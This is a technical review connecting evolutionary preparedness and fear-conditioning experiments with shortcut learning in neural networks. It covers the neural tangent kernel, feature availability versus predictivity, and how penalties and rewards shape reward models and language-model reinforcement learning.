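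A penalty that kills the learner is another reason to avoid something from birth. Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, studied this with a population of 100 simulated agents. At each step, an agent chose one of ten options, each with a reward between 0 and 20. Between zero and seven of the options were dangerous, and choosing a dangerous one killed the agent half the time. The agents learned the value of each option by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 0.3. They also inherited a number for each option, which Lindström and colleagues call its preparedness. An agent chose option i with a probability proportional to

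exp(Q_i + P_i)

Here Q_i is the learned value and P_i is the inherited preparedness. If two options have the same learned value but one has a preparedness of −3 and the other has zero, the agent chooses the first about 5% as often as the second. All the P values started at zero, and occasional mutations changed them by up to 20 in either direction. Agents that had collected more reward were more likely to replace those that had died.

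After 50,000 steps, agents in dangerous worlds had evolved strong inherited preferences for certain options. The strength of these preferences increased almost in proportion to the number of dangerous options. Agents also evolved inherited aversions, but these were about equally strong at every level of danger, even when nothing was dangerous. Lindström and colleagues attribute the aversions in the safe worlds to something like random drift, since the aversions did little harm there. An inherited bias may therefore have evolved without being useful.

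Preparedness sharply reduced deaths but also the reward agents collected, because it kept them from exploring options that had become better. For agents that learned only from their own choices, it was the only way to acquire an aversion to a deadly option, since they could not learn from a choice that killed them. Other agents could learn by watching another agent die and could pass what they had learned to their offspring. This combination came to dominate in many of the changing environments, but preparedness also evolved in them. When Lindström and colleagues also let the dangers move from one option to another, preparedness contributed little.

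The simulation explains why an animal might avoid something it has never encountered. It does not explain why rats learn faster about tastes than lights after illness, because every agent had the same learning rate for every option and evolution could not change it. The agents instead evolved an aversion that was present before any learning. Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that inheritance and learning could be combined in other ways. Letting learning rates evolve for each combination of cue and penalty would test more directly how selective associations arise.

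### Snakes, guns and spiders

Most of the evidence about people comes from one type of experiment. Participants look at pictures, some of which are followed by a mild electric shock, while electrodes measure how much they sweat. Within each category, such as snakes or flowers, one picture is followed by the shock and another never is. Researchers measure learning as the difference between the responses to these two pictures. If the shocks only made people more nervous about snakes in general, this difference wouldn't change, because the responses to both snake pictures would rise equally.

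Researchers have reported that people associate snakes, angry faces and the faces of other racial groups with shock more quickly, or for longer, than flowers, happy faces and faces of their own group. As Lindström and colleagues recount, captive rhesus monkeys also learned to fear snakes, but not flowers, by watching other monkeys react fearfully. The learners had never encountered a snake before, so their bias can't have come from earlier encounters.

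However, these experiments used only one kind of outcome. Snakes may simply hold people's attention, in which case people might learn equally fast that a snake picture precedes a prize. The preparedness account instead holds that people are prepared to associate snakes with harm in particular.

The most common argument for preparedness in people has been that conditioned fear of snakes and spiders extinguishes slowly. In a 2018 systematic review, Fredrik Åhs and colleagues found this in only a minority of the relevant experiments. Counting positive results is crude, since small experiments often miss real effects. Still, slow extinction does not appear reliable enough to be a sign of evolved fear.

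The bias also extends beyond ancestral threats. Stussi and colleagues report that some studies found that fear of pointed guns is as persistent as fear of snakes, while others found that fear of ancestral threats is more persistent. In their own earlier work, associations of baby faces and erotic images with electric stimulation were also persistent. Preparedness theory has difficulty explaining that last result because it is a theory of threats, but the relevance account predicts it. However, babies and sex both have a long evolutionary history, so the result leaves open whether something without one can be relevant enough to have this effect.

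### Faces from other groups

In 2005, Olsson and colleagues showed Black and White Americans two faces from each group and paired one face from each group with a shock. When the shocks stopped, participants stopped responding to the face from their own group but kept responding to the face from the other group. Researchers had claimed a similar persistence for snakes, but Dang and colleagues doubt that the bias toward faces is prepared learning, which would require an evolved readiness to fear other races. Human populations separated too recently for such a readiness to have evolved, and it has no obvious advantage. In another experiment, the bias disappeared once the experimenter told participants that there would be no more shocks and removed the electrode, whereas evolved fear learning is supposed to persist despite such information.

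Tiago Maia proposed latent inhibition as an alternative explanation. People have seen many harmless faces from their own group, so they may be slower to associate another such face with shock. The weaker association would then be easier to extinguish.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule complicates this last step, because a higher α speeds up extinction as well as learning. Suppose an unfamiliar face has an α of 0.3 and a familiar one 0.1, with β at 1 and λ at −1. After eight shocks, their strengths are −0.94 and −0.57. After eight further trials, now without shock, they are −0.05 and −0.25. The response to the familiar face is then the stronger one, which is the opposite of what Olsson and colleagues found. Maia's explanation works better if the unfamiliar face becomes familiar during training. If its α has fallen to 0.1 by the time the shocks stop, its strength after the eight trials without shock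 is −0.41, and the response to it is more persistent than the response to the familiar face.

Another experiment is harder to explain by latent inhibition. Navarrete and colleagues assigned people to groups on a trivial basis, such as their supposed perceptual style. Participants still learned to fear faces from the other group more readily than faces from their own, even though the groups were created for the experiment and neither was more familiar. This time, both fear responses extinguished fully. People also could not have evolved alongside these particular groups, although they could have evolved a general readiness to favour their own side.

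Dang and colleagues suggest that people extend their good opinion of themselves to their own group, and that faces they already like take longer to acquire a bad meaning. They also suggest that where there is real hostility between groups, the other group's faces start out with a negative value, so fear of them lasts. This fits both experiments, but it is still a hypothesis, with tests proposed. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a different starting value would not be enough on its own to explain the results. Learning is measured as the difference between two faces from the same group, and their shared starting value cancels out if both associative strengths change at the same rate. For the explanation to work under this rule, liking would have to slow the learning itself.

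### Making neutral shapes relevant

The most direct test of the relevance account uses stimuli with no evolutionary history. Stussi and colleagues gave 72 people a task in which geometric figures appeared before a target. Some figures always predicted where the target would appear, either on the same side as the figure or on the opposite side. Others did not predict its location. They then used all the figures in fear conditioning with a mild electric stimulation, and measured each participant's achievement motivation, meaning the desire to do well.

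On average, people acquired a larger fear response, measured by sweating, to the helpful figures (0.11) than to the unhelpful ones (0.04). At least early in training, the difference depended on the participant's achievement motivation. People with high motivation had estimated responses of 0.15 to helpful figures and −0.02 to unhelpful ones. Those with low motivation had estimated responses of 0.11 and 0.13, and so showed no detectable bias. The two kinds of figure didn't differ in how quickly the fear extinguished, contrary to what Stussi and colleagues had predicted.

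The evidence that motivation affects the bias is suggestive but not conclusive. A planned comparison of early training supported an effect (p = 0.026), but the broader test of whether motivation altered the bias differently in early and late training was not significant (p = 0.074). Excluding one participant, who responded strongly in the wrong direction to the unhelpful figures, roughly doubled the estimated learning about those figures.

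Even if the effect is real, the experiment doesn't clearly separate relevance from experience. The helpful figures were relevant because they had predicted where the target would appear. People learn faster about cues that have been good predictors, so we would also expect more learning about these figures from learned predictiveness. The influence of motivation seems to favour relevance, but ambitious participants may have paid closer attention during the first task and so learned more about which figures were predictive. A better test would make figures matter to people without making them better predictors, for instance by linking them to a prize that participants either want or don't want.

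## Predicting which feature a neural network will use

A neural network has biases before training, even though it has no evolutionary history. These biases come from its architecture, its initial weights and the way its inputs encode each feature, all of which an engineer can examine before training begins. A useful first step is to look at how a correction on one training example changes the network's output on others.

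### How a penalty on one example spreads

For example, a model might score answers by adding two weighted features, length and insult. Length is 2 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Insult is 1 for an insulting answer and 0 for a polite one. Both weights start at zero, and a rater gives a long, insulting answer a score of −1.

One training step changes each weight by the learning rate (0.1) times the error times the feature's value. The length weight becomes −0.2 and the insult weight becomes −0.1. The model now scores a long, polite answer at −0.4 and a short insult at −0.1, so the penalty carries over four times as strongly to the polite answer as to the insult.

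The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, describes this spread for any network. It assigns a number K to each pair of examples, and a small training step on example x′ changes the output on example x by

change in f(x) = η × K(x, x′) × error on x′

Here η is the learning rate. To find K, one works out how much a slight increase in each weight would change the output on x and on x′, multiplies the two changes for each weight, and adds up the products. K is 4 for the long insult and the long polite answer, and 1 for the long insult and the short insult.

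For a whole training set, the kernel is a table with one row and one column per example. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error across the examples that training shrinks without changing their shape, and each has an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast it shrinks. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, start from a standard result for networks that learn by reducing the squared error while the kernel stays fixed:

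error along eigenvector i at time t = starting error × exp(−η × λ_i × t)

Suppose two eigenvectors have eigenvalues of 4 and 1. When η × t reaches 0.5, the errors have fallen to exp(−2) = 0.14 and exp(−0.5) = 0.61 of their starting values, so the network has learned 86% of the first component and 39% of the second. In a simple additive model, two features that vary independently would produce these eigenvalues if one were twice the size of the other, because the eigenvalue grows with the square of a feature's size.

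The network also learns the slower component, reaching 95% of it by the time η × t reaches 3, but only if the training data contain errors that the slower feature alone can correct. If every penalized answer is both long and insulting, and every other answer is neither, both features reduce the same error. Length and insult then share the correction in the ratio 4 to 1, so the trained network gives −0.8 for a long, polite answer and −0.2 for a short insult. This is the same overshadowing as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the square of a feature's size in place of α.

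### What researchers knew before the theory

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier findings by several groups that networks rely on some features more than on others that predict the label equally well. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that when two image features were equally predictive, networks typically came to represent the one that a linear classifier could more easily decode from the untrained network. Networks sometimes relied on a less predictive feature because it was linearly related to the label and the more predictive feature was not. Other studies describe such results as a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions first.

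In 2021, Pezeshki and colleagues described a related effect called gradient starvation, in which a network that minimizes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, may learn some predictive features and leave others unlearned. The same thing happened to the insult weight in the earlier reward model example. Pezeshki and colleagues described features by a single "strength", but Hermann and colleagues object that this mixes up predictivity and availability. A strong feature could be reliable or merely conspicuous, and a designer would respond differently to each.

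### Availability against predictivity

Hermann and colleagues separated the two by generating artificial data in which they could set each independently. Every example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden features, which they call the core feature and the shortcut. Each feature is a random number whose average is positive for one label and negative for the other. A feature's predictivity is how often its sign matches the label, which increases as these averages move further from zero.

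The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. Each is spread along its own random direction in an input of 100 numbers, and the two directions are added together. Hermann and colleagues changed availability in two ways:

- Amplification multiplies a feature before it enters the input. It stands for a feature with a wider range of values or one that the input repeats in many places.
- Nesting passes a feature through one or more random nonlinear layers first, so that the network has to undo more processing to recover it.

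One experiment measured which feature a trained network used by giving it 900 probes covering an even grid of values for both features. A network that follows only the shortcut gets a reliance score of +1, and one that follows only the core feature gets −1. Some reliance on the shortcut may be sensible because it also carries information, so the shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically best classifier. With the experiment's settings and a shortcut of predictivity 0.85, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

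The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. Each network trained on 3,200 examples, and the results are averages over ten runs. When the shortcut was also right 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever feature was more amplified. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive than the core feature.

Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues showed this with a shortcut of predictivity 0.85 that was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, so the experiment provides little evidence about features of similar size. Nonlinear units also increased the bias. Linear networks came close to the best classifier, but networks with just one hidden layer of nonlinear units clearly preferred the shortcut. As expected, networks also preferred a shallowly embedded feature to a deeply embedded one.

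The same pattern appeared in images. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and the size of each shape determined how available its feature was. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the circle when the circle was larger. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased toward the circle even when its colour was the less reliable guide. This may explain why image classifiers often rely on the background, which usually takes up more of a photograph than the object does.

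Hermann and colleagues tested that explanation on Waterbirds, a set of images that combine photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. The classifier used the background more than its predictivity could justify. That alone wouldn't prove that the background is more available, since "more available" could just be a name for whatever predictivity doesn't explain. Changing the images gave stronger evidence. The classifier relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, and also when they removed patches of the background, blurred the background or added noise to it.

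### What the theory predicts about nonlinear networks

Hermann and colleagues also used the kernel of a very wide two-layer network to explain why nonlinear units matter. They asked how much the shape of the learned function depends on the scale of each feature. For linear units, they proved that neither feature matters more than the other. For ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, the function is more sensitive to feature 1 when

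a₁ × μ₁ > a₂ × μ₂

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28 and a predictivity of 0.85 to 1.04. By this rule, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time overtakes a core feature that is right 90% of the time once its amplification is 1.24 times as large. A shortcut that is right only 60% of the time needs about five times the amplification.

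These thresholds are rough because the proof replaces the true kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that examples of the same class hardly vary. Even under these assumptions, the two features differ only from the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure onwards, so a small change of scale would make almost no difference. The rule is more useful for ranking features than for finding exactly where one overtakes another.

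The theorem that finds no bias in linear networks is also limited, because it measures how the function responds to a change of scale, not how much weight each feature gets. If examples of the same class hardly vary, the two features are almost perfectly redundant, and the linear function in the proof weights equally predictive features by the square of their amplification, as the additive model did with length and insult. In the experiments, the two features disagreed on some examples, so the linear networks made errors that only the less available feature could correct. A linear model therefore does not protect against a spurious feature that always occurs with the intended one.

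### Measuring availability in real images

Nobody sets the amplification of a background in a photograph, so a designer needs to measure availability in some other way. Lim and colleagues propose a measure based on the kernel. One writes down the label that a feature alone would give each example, +1 or −1, and checks how far this pattern lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues:

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖)

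Here g is the list of labels, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, a feature that matches the first eigenvector has an availability of 4/√17 ≈ 0.97, and one that matches the second has an availability of 1/√17 ≈ 0.24.

Lim and colleagues also define predictability, their version of predictivity, as the average product of the feature's label and the true label. They report 0.950 for Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour indicates the correct label in 95% of the training examples. The formula would give 0.90, because the 5% of mismatches count as −1. The reported numbers are instead rates of agreement between the feature's label and the true label: 0.950 for Colored-MNIST and for Patched-MNIST, where a small patch in the corner indicates the correct label, 0.987 for Waterbirds, 0.991 for CelebA (photographs of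 celebrities, classified by hair colour) and 0.975 for dogs and cats.

The values for the photographs are so high because Lim and colleagues based the labels on a trained network's predictions, not on the background or the person's sex alone. They gave each group the label that the network predicted for most of its images. In Waterbirds, the label is "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. The network classified 93% of those as waterbirds, compared with 47% of waterbirds on land and 24% of landbirds on water.

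The shortcut label had higher average availability than the true label in every data set. The table gives the difference after 1,000 training updates, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored-MNIST | Patched-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.016 ± 0.006 |
| Squared error | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.026 ± 0.009 | 0.083 ± 0.004 | 0.012 ± 0.005 |
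| Cross-entropy with a cost for large outputs | 0.018 ± 0.006 | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.073 ± 0.022 | 0.014 ± 0.004 |

The direction is consistent, but most of the differences are small. For Waterbirds with cross-entropy, the spread is three times the difference, although this could be a misprint, since the dataset's other two spreads are below 0.01. The results for photographs are also somewhat circular, because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut label to match what the network had learned, and a network's kernel tends to align with what it learns during training. High availability at that point is weaker evidence than the same value before training would be.

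A larger difference also doesn't mean that the network relies more on the shortcut. Colored-MNIST has by far the largest difference, but the network still learned the digits and reached about 92% accuracy on test images where colour didn't help. It would have reached over 98% with training on ordinary digits.

In an experiment with images of dogs and cats, most of the cats in the training set were dark and most of the dogs were light. A network that started from random weights relied on colour, which was more available than species for much of training. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many dogs and cats, relied on species, which was more available in that network. The measure of availability was right in both cases, and the difference between the networks suggests that pretraining can change which feature a network will use.

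The availability measure failed on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds. The network first learned to classify every image as a landbird, which was right for 78% of the training images. As a result, the background looked less available than the true label early in training, yet the network's final predictions followed the background more closely than the true label. When the measure compares only the intended feature with one suspected shortcut, it can miss an even easier rule that the network learns first. Lim and colleagues also found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label, so the measure doesn't separate availability from predictivity as cleanly as the artificial data did.

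### Why limiting the margin does not remove the preference

A network's margin on an example is how far its output lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, so training keeps enlarging them, and a feature with large values needs only a small weight to do this. In 2023, Puli and colleagues argued that this tendency towards large margins is a main cause of reliance on shortcuts. If they are right, adding a loss term that grows with the size of the outputs should reduce that reliance. Their argument matters for penalties because reward models are also usually trained with cross-entropy, applied to the difference between two scores.

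Lim and colleagues show that a strong cost of this kind leaves much of the preference in place. If f is the output, y the label and c the strength of the cost, the loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−y × f)) + (c/2) × f²

When c is large, outputs stay close to zero, where the first term of the loss is approximately log 2 − y × f/2. The whole loss then equals (c/2) × (f − y/(2c))² plus a constant, which is squared error with a target of y/(2c) instead of y. This smaller target shrinks all the weights of a linear network by the same factor, so the boundary between the classes is the same as with squared error on y.

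Squared error also favors the shortcut. Suppose two equally large features separate the classes, the shortcut in 90% of the examples and the core feature in the other 10%. If the variance within each group of examples is 0.5, the final weights are 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.64 for the shortcut and 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.17 for the core feature. If the variance is only 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91. Variation between examples therefore matters as much as the number of examples, and Lim and colleagues criticize theories that assume this variation is small, including that of Hermann and colleagues.

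However, these weights are the best linear fit to the training data. Hermann and colleagues measure shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it, so by their measure this network would have little or no bias. It relies on the shortcut because the shortcut is more predictive in the training data. Limiting the margin can't correct that, but different training examples could. Limiting the margin may still be useful, though. In Lim and colleagues' small simulations, it moved the boundary of a network trained with cross-entropy, but only towards the boundary that squared error produces.

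### Whether the order of training matters

The kernel results describe a network whose way of responding to examples never changes, while Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, try to describe how a network's responses change during training. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies, which are to push the weights towards a part of the network that detects the core feature or towards a part that detects the shortcut. The example's payoff is the drop in its own loss after the update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread among the examples, though examples occasionally switch at random.

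The theory has two stable outcomes, one for each strategy. The core strategy can do better if every example follows it, but the shortcut strategy does better in a mixed population once the network has started to learn the shortcut. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training on all the examples at once (full-batch training) ends with the shortcut strategy, while training on small random batches ends with the core strategy. With small batches, several examples that follow the core strategy can land in the same batch by chance and reinforce one another, whereas in full-batch training the majority always outweighs them.

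In a test on Colored-MNIST, colour accounted for 25% of the variation between images and digit class for 17%. Networks learned colour first and digits later. After full-batch training, the gradients of the examples still separated clearly by colour, but after training with batches of 128 they separated by digit class. Accuracy was 97.1% with the full batch and 98.1% with small batches. This difference is poor evidence about which feature the networks relied on, because the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, in which colour still helps. The change in the gradients is more informative.

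The proof assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features. Li and colleagues checked this by retraining the last layer with a method that favours using few neurons, and found three neurons for digits and one for colour among 32. But such a method tends to find small groups whether or not the network keeps the features apart. The theory also defines the core feature as always right, so using it can correct the errors left by the shortcut. If both features were always right, nothing would push the network away from the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues trained with batches of 64 and still found a strong bias, so small batches are not a reliable remedy.

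### Language models

There is some newer evidence from language models, but neither of the studies below was designed to compare two equally predictive features.

*Belief-Sim* (2026), a paper on simulating which groups of people believe misinformation, tests whether fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models rely on shortcuts. The test removes or alters a suspected shortcut in the input and counts how often the predicted label changes. Labels hardly ever changed when only the final classifier had been trained, but changed more often when all the weights had been trained. The highest rate was 11%, for Qwen on one of the data sets, compared with zero when only its classifier had been trained.

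Training only the last layer amounts to fitting a linear model to fixed features, so this result is consistent with the finding that linear models are less biased. A simpler explanation could also be that full training changes far more weights and can fit the training set more closely, including any accidental cues in it.

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models learned to solve artificial arithmetic problems step by step. Some problems contained a number that was directly correlated with the answer. Throughout training, the models skipped intermediate steps more often on these problems than on problems overall. A shortcut can therefore change how a model reaches an answer as well as which answer it gives. But the shortcut here made the problem easier, so the result may be better evidence about how models save work than about how they choose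 between two equally good predictors.

### How far the theory reaches

The exponential formula is exact when the output is linear in the weights, and also in the limit of an infinitely wide network. In networks of ordinary size, the kernel changes during training, often in the direction of whatever the network is learning, so a calculation made at the start becomes less accurate as training continues. The calculation should be most reliable for light fine-tuning, where the weights move little, and least reliable for long training from random weights.

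The experiments on images used class labels rather than penalties. The formula is easy to apply to a network that learns to predict a penalty by reducing its squared error, because the penalties replace the labels. Reversing the sign of all the labels would then reverse the outputs without changing the speed of learning, though real networks may not treat penalties and rewards alike. The formula is harder to apply to a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning, because the formula assumes a fixed set of examples and the chatbot's own behaviour determines which examples it receives penalties for.

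None of these studies crossed two features with two kinds of feedback, so they show only differences in availability, not selective association.

### Ranking candidate features before training

Within these limits, the theory suggests a way to rank features before spending anything on training:

1. List the intended feature, every spurious feature that might accompany it, and the trivial rule that no answer deserves a penalty. Lim and colleagues' failure with the smaller birds shows why the trivial rule belongs on the list. For each feature, mark every training example +1 or −1.
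2. Calculate how often each feature agrees with the penalty. Then count the examples on which the intended feature and each spurious feature disagree. If there are none, the data can't favour the intended feature, and availability will decide.
3. Take a random sample of examples, such as the 500 that Lim and colleagues used, and calculate each feature's availability from the model's starting weights. If the model has a new output layer whose weights start at zero, this is cheap. At that point K for two examples is just the product of their activations in the last hidden layer, multiplied entry by entry and added up.
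4. Repeat the calculation on several samples, because Lim and colleagues found that the values vary with the choice of examples.
5. Rank the features. One that leads on both predictivity and availability is the likely winner. If a spurious feature is more available and the intended one more predictive, the theory gives no dependable threshold, and a short trial run is safer than a calculation.

For a reward model that learns from pairs of answers, all of this applies to the difference between the two. A feature counts as +1 if only the first answer has it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both or neither do. The trivial rule has no effect on the comparison, since it gives both answers the same score.

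Suppose that insults agree with the penalty in 98% of a set of rated answers and length agrees in 95%, but length has an availability of 0.30 and insults only 0.10. The model will probably learn length first. Whether it later learns to penalize insults depends largely on the short, insulting answers and the long, polite ones in the training set, because only those produce errors that the model can't correct by using length.

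## When networks learn penalties differently from rewards

Pigeons and rats show a bias with lights and tones. A network whose only feedback is a number could have a similar bias only if it treated a penalty differently from a reward of the same size. A short argument shows that an untrained network treats the two the same on average if several conditions hold. Training a chatbot breaks some of these conditions, and each broken condition could introduce a bias.

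### Flipping the sign of the last layer

Suppose the early layers of a network turn an input into a list of activations, and the last layer outputs a weighted sum of those activations as the prediction f. The argument requires a loss that stays the same when f and the target y both change sign. Squared error works because (f − y)² equals (−f + y)². Cross-entropy with labels of +1 and −1 also works because it depends only on the product y × f.

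A training run with targets of −1 for some examples and 0 for the rest has a mirror image that uses the same examples in the same order, but with +1 in place of −1. The mirror run starts from the same initial weights, except that those in the last layer have the opposite sign. If the original run's first prediction is f, the mirror run's is −f, and its error has the opposite sign too.

Each last-layer weight changes in proportion to the error times an activation, so the last layers of the two runs change by equal amounts in opposite directions. Each early weight changes in proportion to the error times the last-layer weights through which it acts. Both factors have opposite signs in the two runs, so their product is the same and the early layers change identically. After the first step, the runs therefore still have identical early layers and last layers with opposite signs, and the same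 reasoning applies to every later step.

The smallest example is a network with one early weight and one last-layer weight, an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1:

| | Penalty run | Reward run |
|---|---|---|
| Target | −1 | +1 |
| Early weight, last weight | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, −0.2 |
| Prediction | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Error (target minus prediction) | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Early weight after one step | 0.478 | 0.478 |
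| Last weight after one step | 0.145 | −0.145 |

Engineers usually draw starting weights from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, so a network is as likely to start with a given set of last-layer weights as with their negatives. Every training run on a penalty therefore has an equally likely counterpart on a reward that relies on the same features to the same degree. A particular network may still tie length to a penalty more readily than to a reward because of its starting weights, but such differences average out over many networks. They don't arise at all if the last layer starts at exactly zero, because negating its weights then changes nothing.

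The same reasoning applies to two kinds of penalty, such as when a network has one output that predicts illness and another that predicts shock. Swapping the two outputs' last-layer weights and targets turns a run where taste precedes illness into one where taste precedes shock. If the loss treats both outputs alike and their weights come from the same distribution, the interaction contrast is zero on average. The network may well learn about taste faster than about light, but it will do so with either penalty.

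A network learns penalties and rewards in the same way only under certain conditions. Penalties and rewards must be equally large and accompany the same inputs. The output must be able to go as far below zero as above it, and the training algorithm must use the same step sizes for both signs. The network's behaviour must not affect which examples it sees. A reward model that learns from a fixed set of paired answers can meet all these conditions, because flipping the sign of its scores and swapping the preferred and rejected answers leaves the loss unchanged.

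In the mirror-image runs, the early layers learn exactly the same thing from a penalty as they would from an equal reward. A network penalized for producing a password could therefore learn to represent that password quite well. An experiment with Pythia-160M, a small language model, found a weak version of this effect. Training first made 2,560 random passwords very unlikely after the word "regular". The model then learned to produce 95% of them after the word "reverse". At the best point in this later training, it also gave the correct tokens (small pieces of text) of the remaining passwords a probability 13% above chance, although it had only received penalties for those passwords. The effect appeared in some models but not others and required freezing half of the network, so it shows only that a network can reuse text it has learned to avoid.

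### Where the probability goes

A chatbot doesn't output a single number. It gives every possible next token a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …)

A common way to penalize a token is to lower the logarithm of its probability. With a step of size one, this lowers the token's own score by 1 − p and raises the score of every other token by that token's probability. Rewarding the token changes the scores by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Here is what one step does when the model has three options:

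| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After a penalty on option 3 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| After a reward for option 3 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| After a penalty on option 1 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The changes in the scores are equal and opposite, but the changes in the probabilities are not. Penalizing option 3 also makes option 2 less likely, even though option 2 was not penalized, and option 1 gains all the probability that the other two lose. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It can arise whenever training lowers the probability of an output, whether to make a model forget something or to teach it a preference. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that it appears even in simple logistic regression with several classes, so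 the softmax output is enough to produce it.

The last row shows the opposite pattern. Penalizing the option the model already favours spreads probability over the alternatives. The effect of a penalty therefore depends heavily on how likely the penalized output was.

Penalties of this kind also have no natural stopping point. The push on a rewarded option's score shrinks towards zero as the option's probability approaches one. In the table, it falls from 0.90 to 0.68 after a single reward. But the push on a penalized option's score grows as the option becomes less likely, from 0.90 to 0.98 in the table.

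The example has no input features, so it can't show which ones the model will associate with the penalty. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives how feedback on one token affects the model's output in other contexts. The reward enters the formula only as a multiplier. The neural tangent kernel, which sets how far the change spreads, is the same for a reward and a penalty. So if a reward for an answer carries over twice as strongly to other long prompts as to other rude ones, a penalty of the same size does too.

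This holds for a single small step. Over many steps, penalties and rewards leave the model with different probabilities, which change the later errors and eventually the kernel. The softmax could therefore make one feature's advantage larger under penalties than under rewards. But there is no obvious reason that it would make the model learn about length faster under penalties and about rudeness faster under rewards.

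Tomihari's analysis also suggests that a penalty on a token may carry over to many contexts. A language model's vectors for different contexts tend to point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Tomihari proves that when these vectors never point in opposing directions, one part of the update affects the sampled token more than any other token in every context. When the reward is negative, that effect is a decrease. A model penalized for a word in an insult may therefore also start to avoid the word in harmless sentences, without having associated the penalty with any particular feature of the prompt.

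### Larger steps for penalties

Developers can also break the symmetry deliberately by using different step sizes for rewards and penalties. Suppose a feature precedes a reward of +1 half the time and a penalty of −1 the other half. With equal step sizes, its predicted value settles around zero. If the steps after a penalty are twice as large, the value V settles where the two expected changes cancel:

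0.5 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 2 × (1 + V), so V = −1/3

A feature that precedes neither a reward nor a penalty keeps a value of zero. The learner acquires an aversion to the feature whose outcomes vary more, even though both features have the same average outcome. This could matter for a chatbot if raters disagree about a topic, because their disagreement alone would give the topic a negative value.

A feature that always precedes a penalty ends at −1 with either step size, but it gets there sooner with larger steps. Larger steps are equivalent to a larger β in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so they can't change which of two equally predictive features that always appear together has the stronger association.

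### Training on penalties alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one version of their language models only with rewards for correct answers and another only with penalties for mistakes, instead of using both as usual. The models attempted 7,500 mathematics problems eight times each, and a program marked every answer +1 or −1. Zhu and colleagues then measured how often at least one of k attempts at a new problem was correct, for k up to 256.

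When Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned only from penalties, it solved more problems than before training at every number of attempts up to 256. When it learned only from rewards, it solved more problems on the first attempt but did worse than before training when given more than eight attempts, because the rewards had made its answers too similar. Qwen3-4B already had strong mathematical ability that its ordinary mode did not use. Penalties alone brought its first-attempt accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, a standard method that uses both kinds of feedback, while rewards alone did not improve the model.

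This result is compatible with the squeezing effect. The penalties preserved variety because the models received them for answers they had just produced themselves, which tend to consist of likely tokens. As in the last row of the table, a penalty on the most likely option spreads the probability out. Zhu and colleagues' loss also uses the probability itself rather than its logarithm, which multiplies each push by the token's probability. In the example, a penalty on option 3 would then give 0.72, 0.20 and 0.09, a much smaller change.

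Penalties on a model's own answers can still do harm. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and penalizes those that score below the group's average. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that these penalties on incorrect answers often left correct answers hardly more likely than before training, or even less likely. In a study of models that use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found that the problem is worse when the incorrect answer was unlikely, as the softmax example would suggest, and when it resembled the correct answer, because penalizing it then makes the correct one less likely too.

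*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) looks at individual tokens instead of whole answers. Penalties helped where the model was undecided about what to write next, and could remove wrong turns there. Where the model was nearly certain, often in the middle of a routine phrase, penalties were more likely to add noise. Rewards also had little room to improve those tokens, so the difference is closer to availability (how much room there is to learn) than to selective association (a feature being easier to tie to a penalty).

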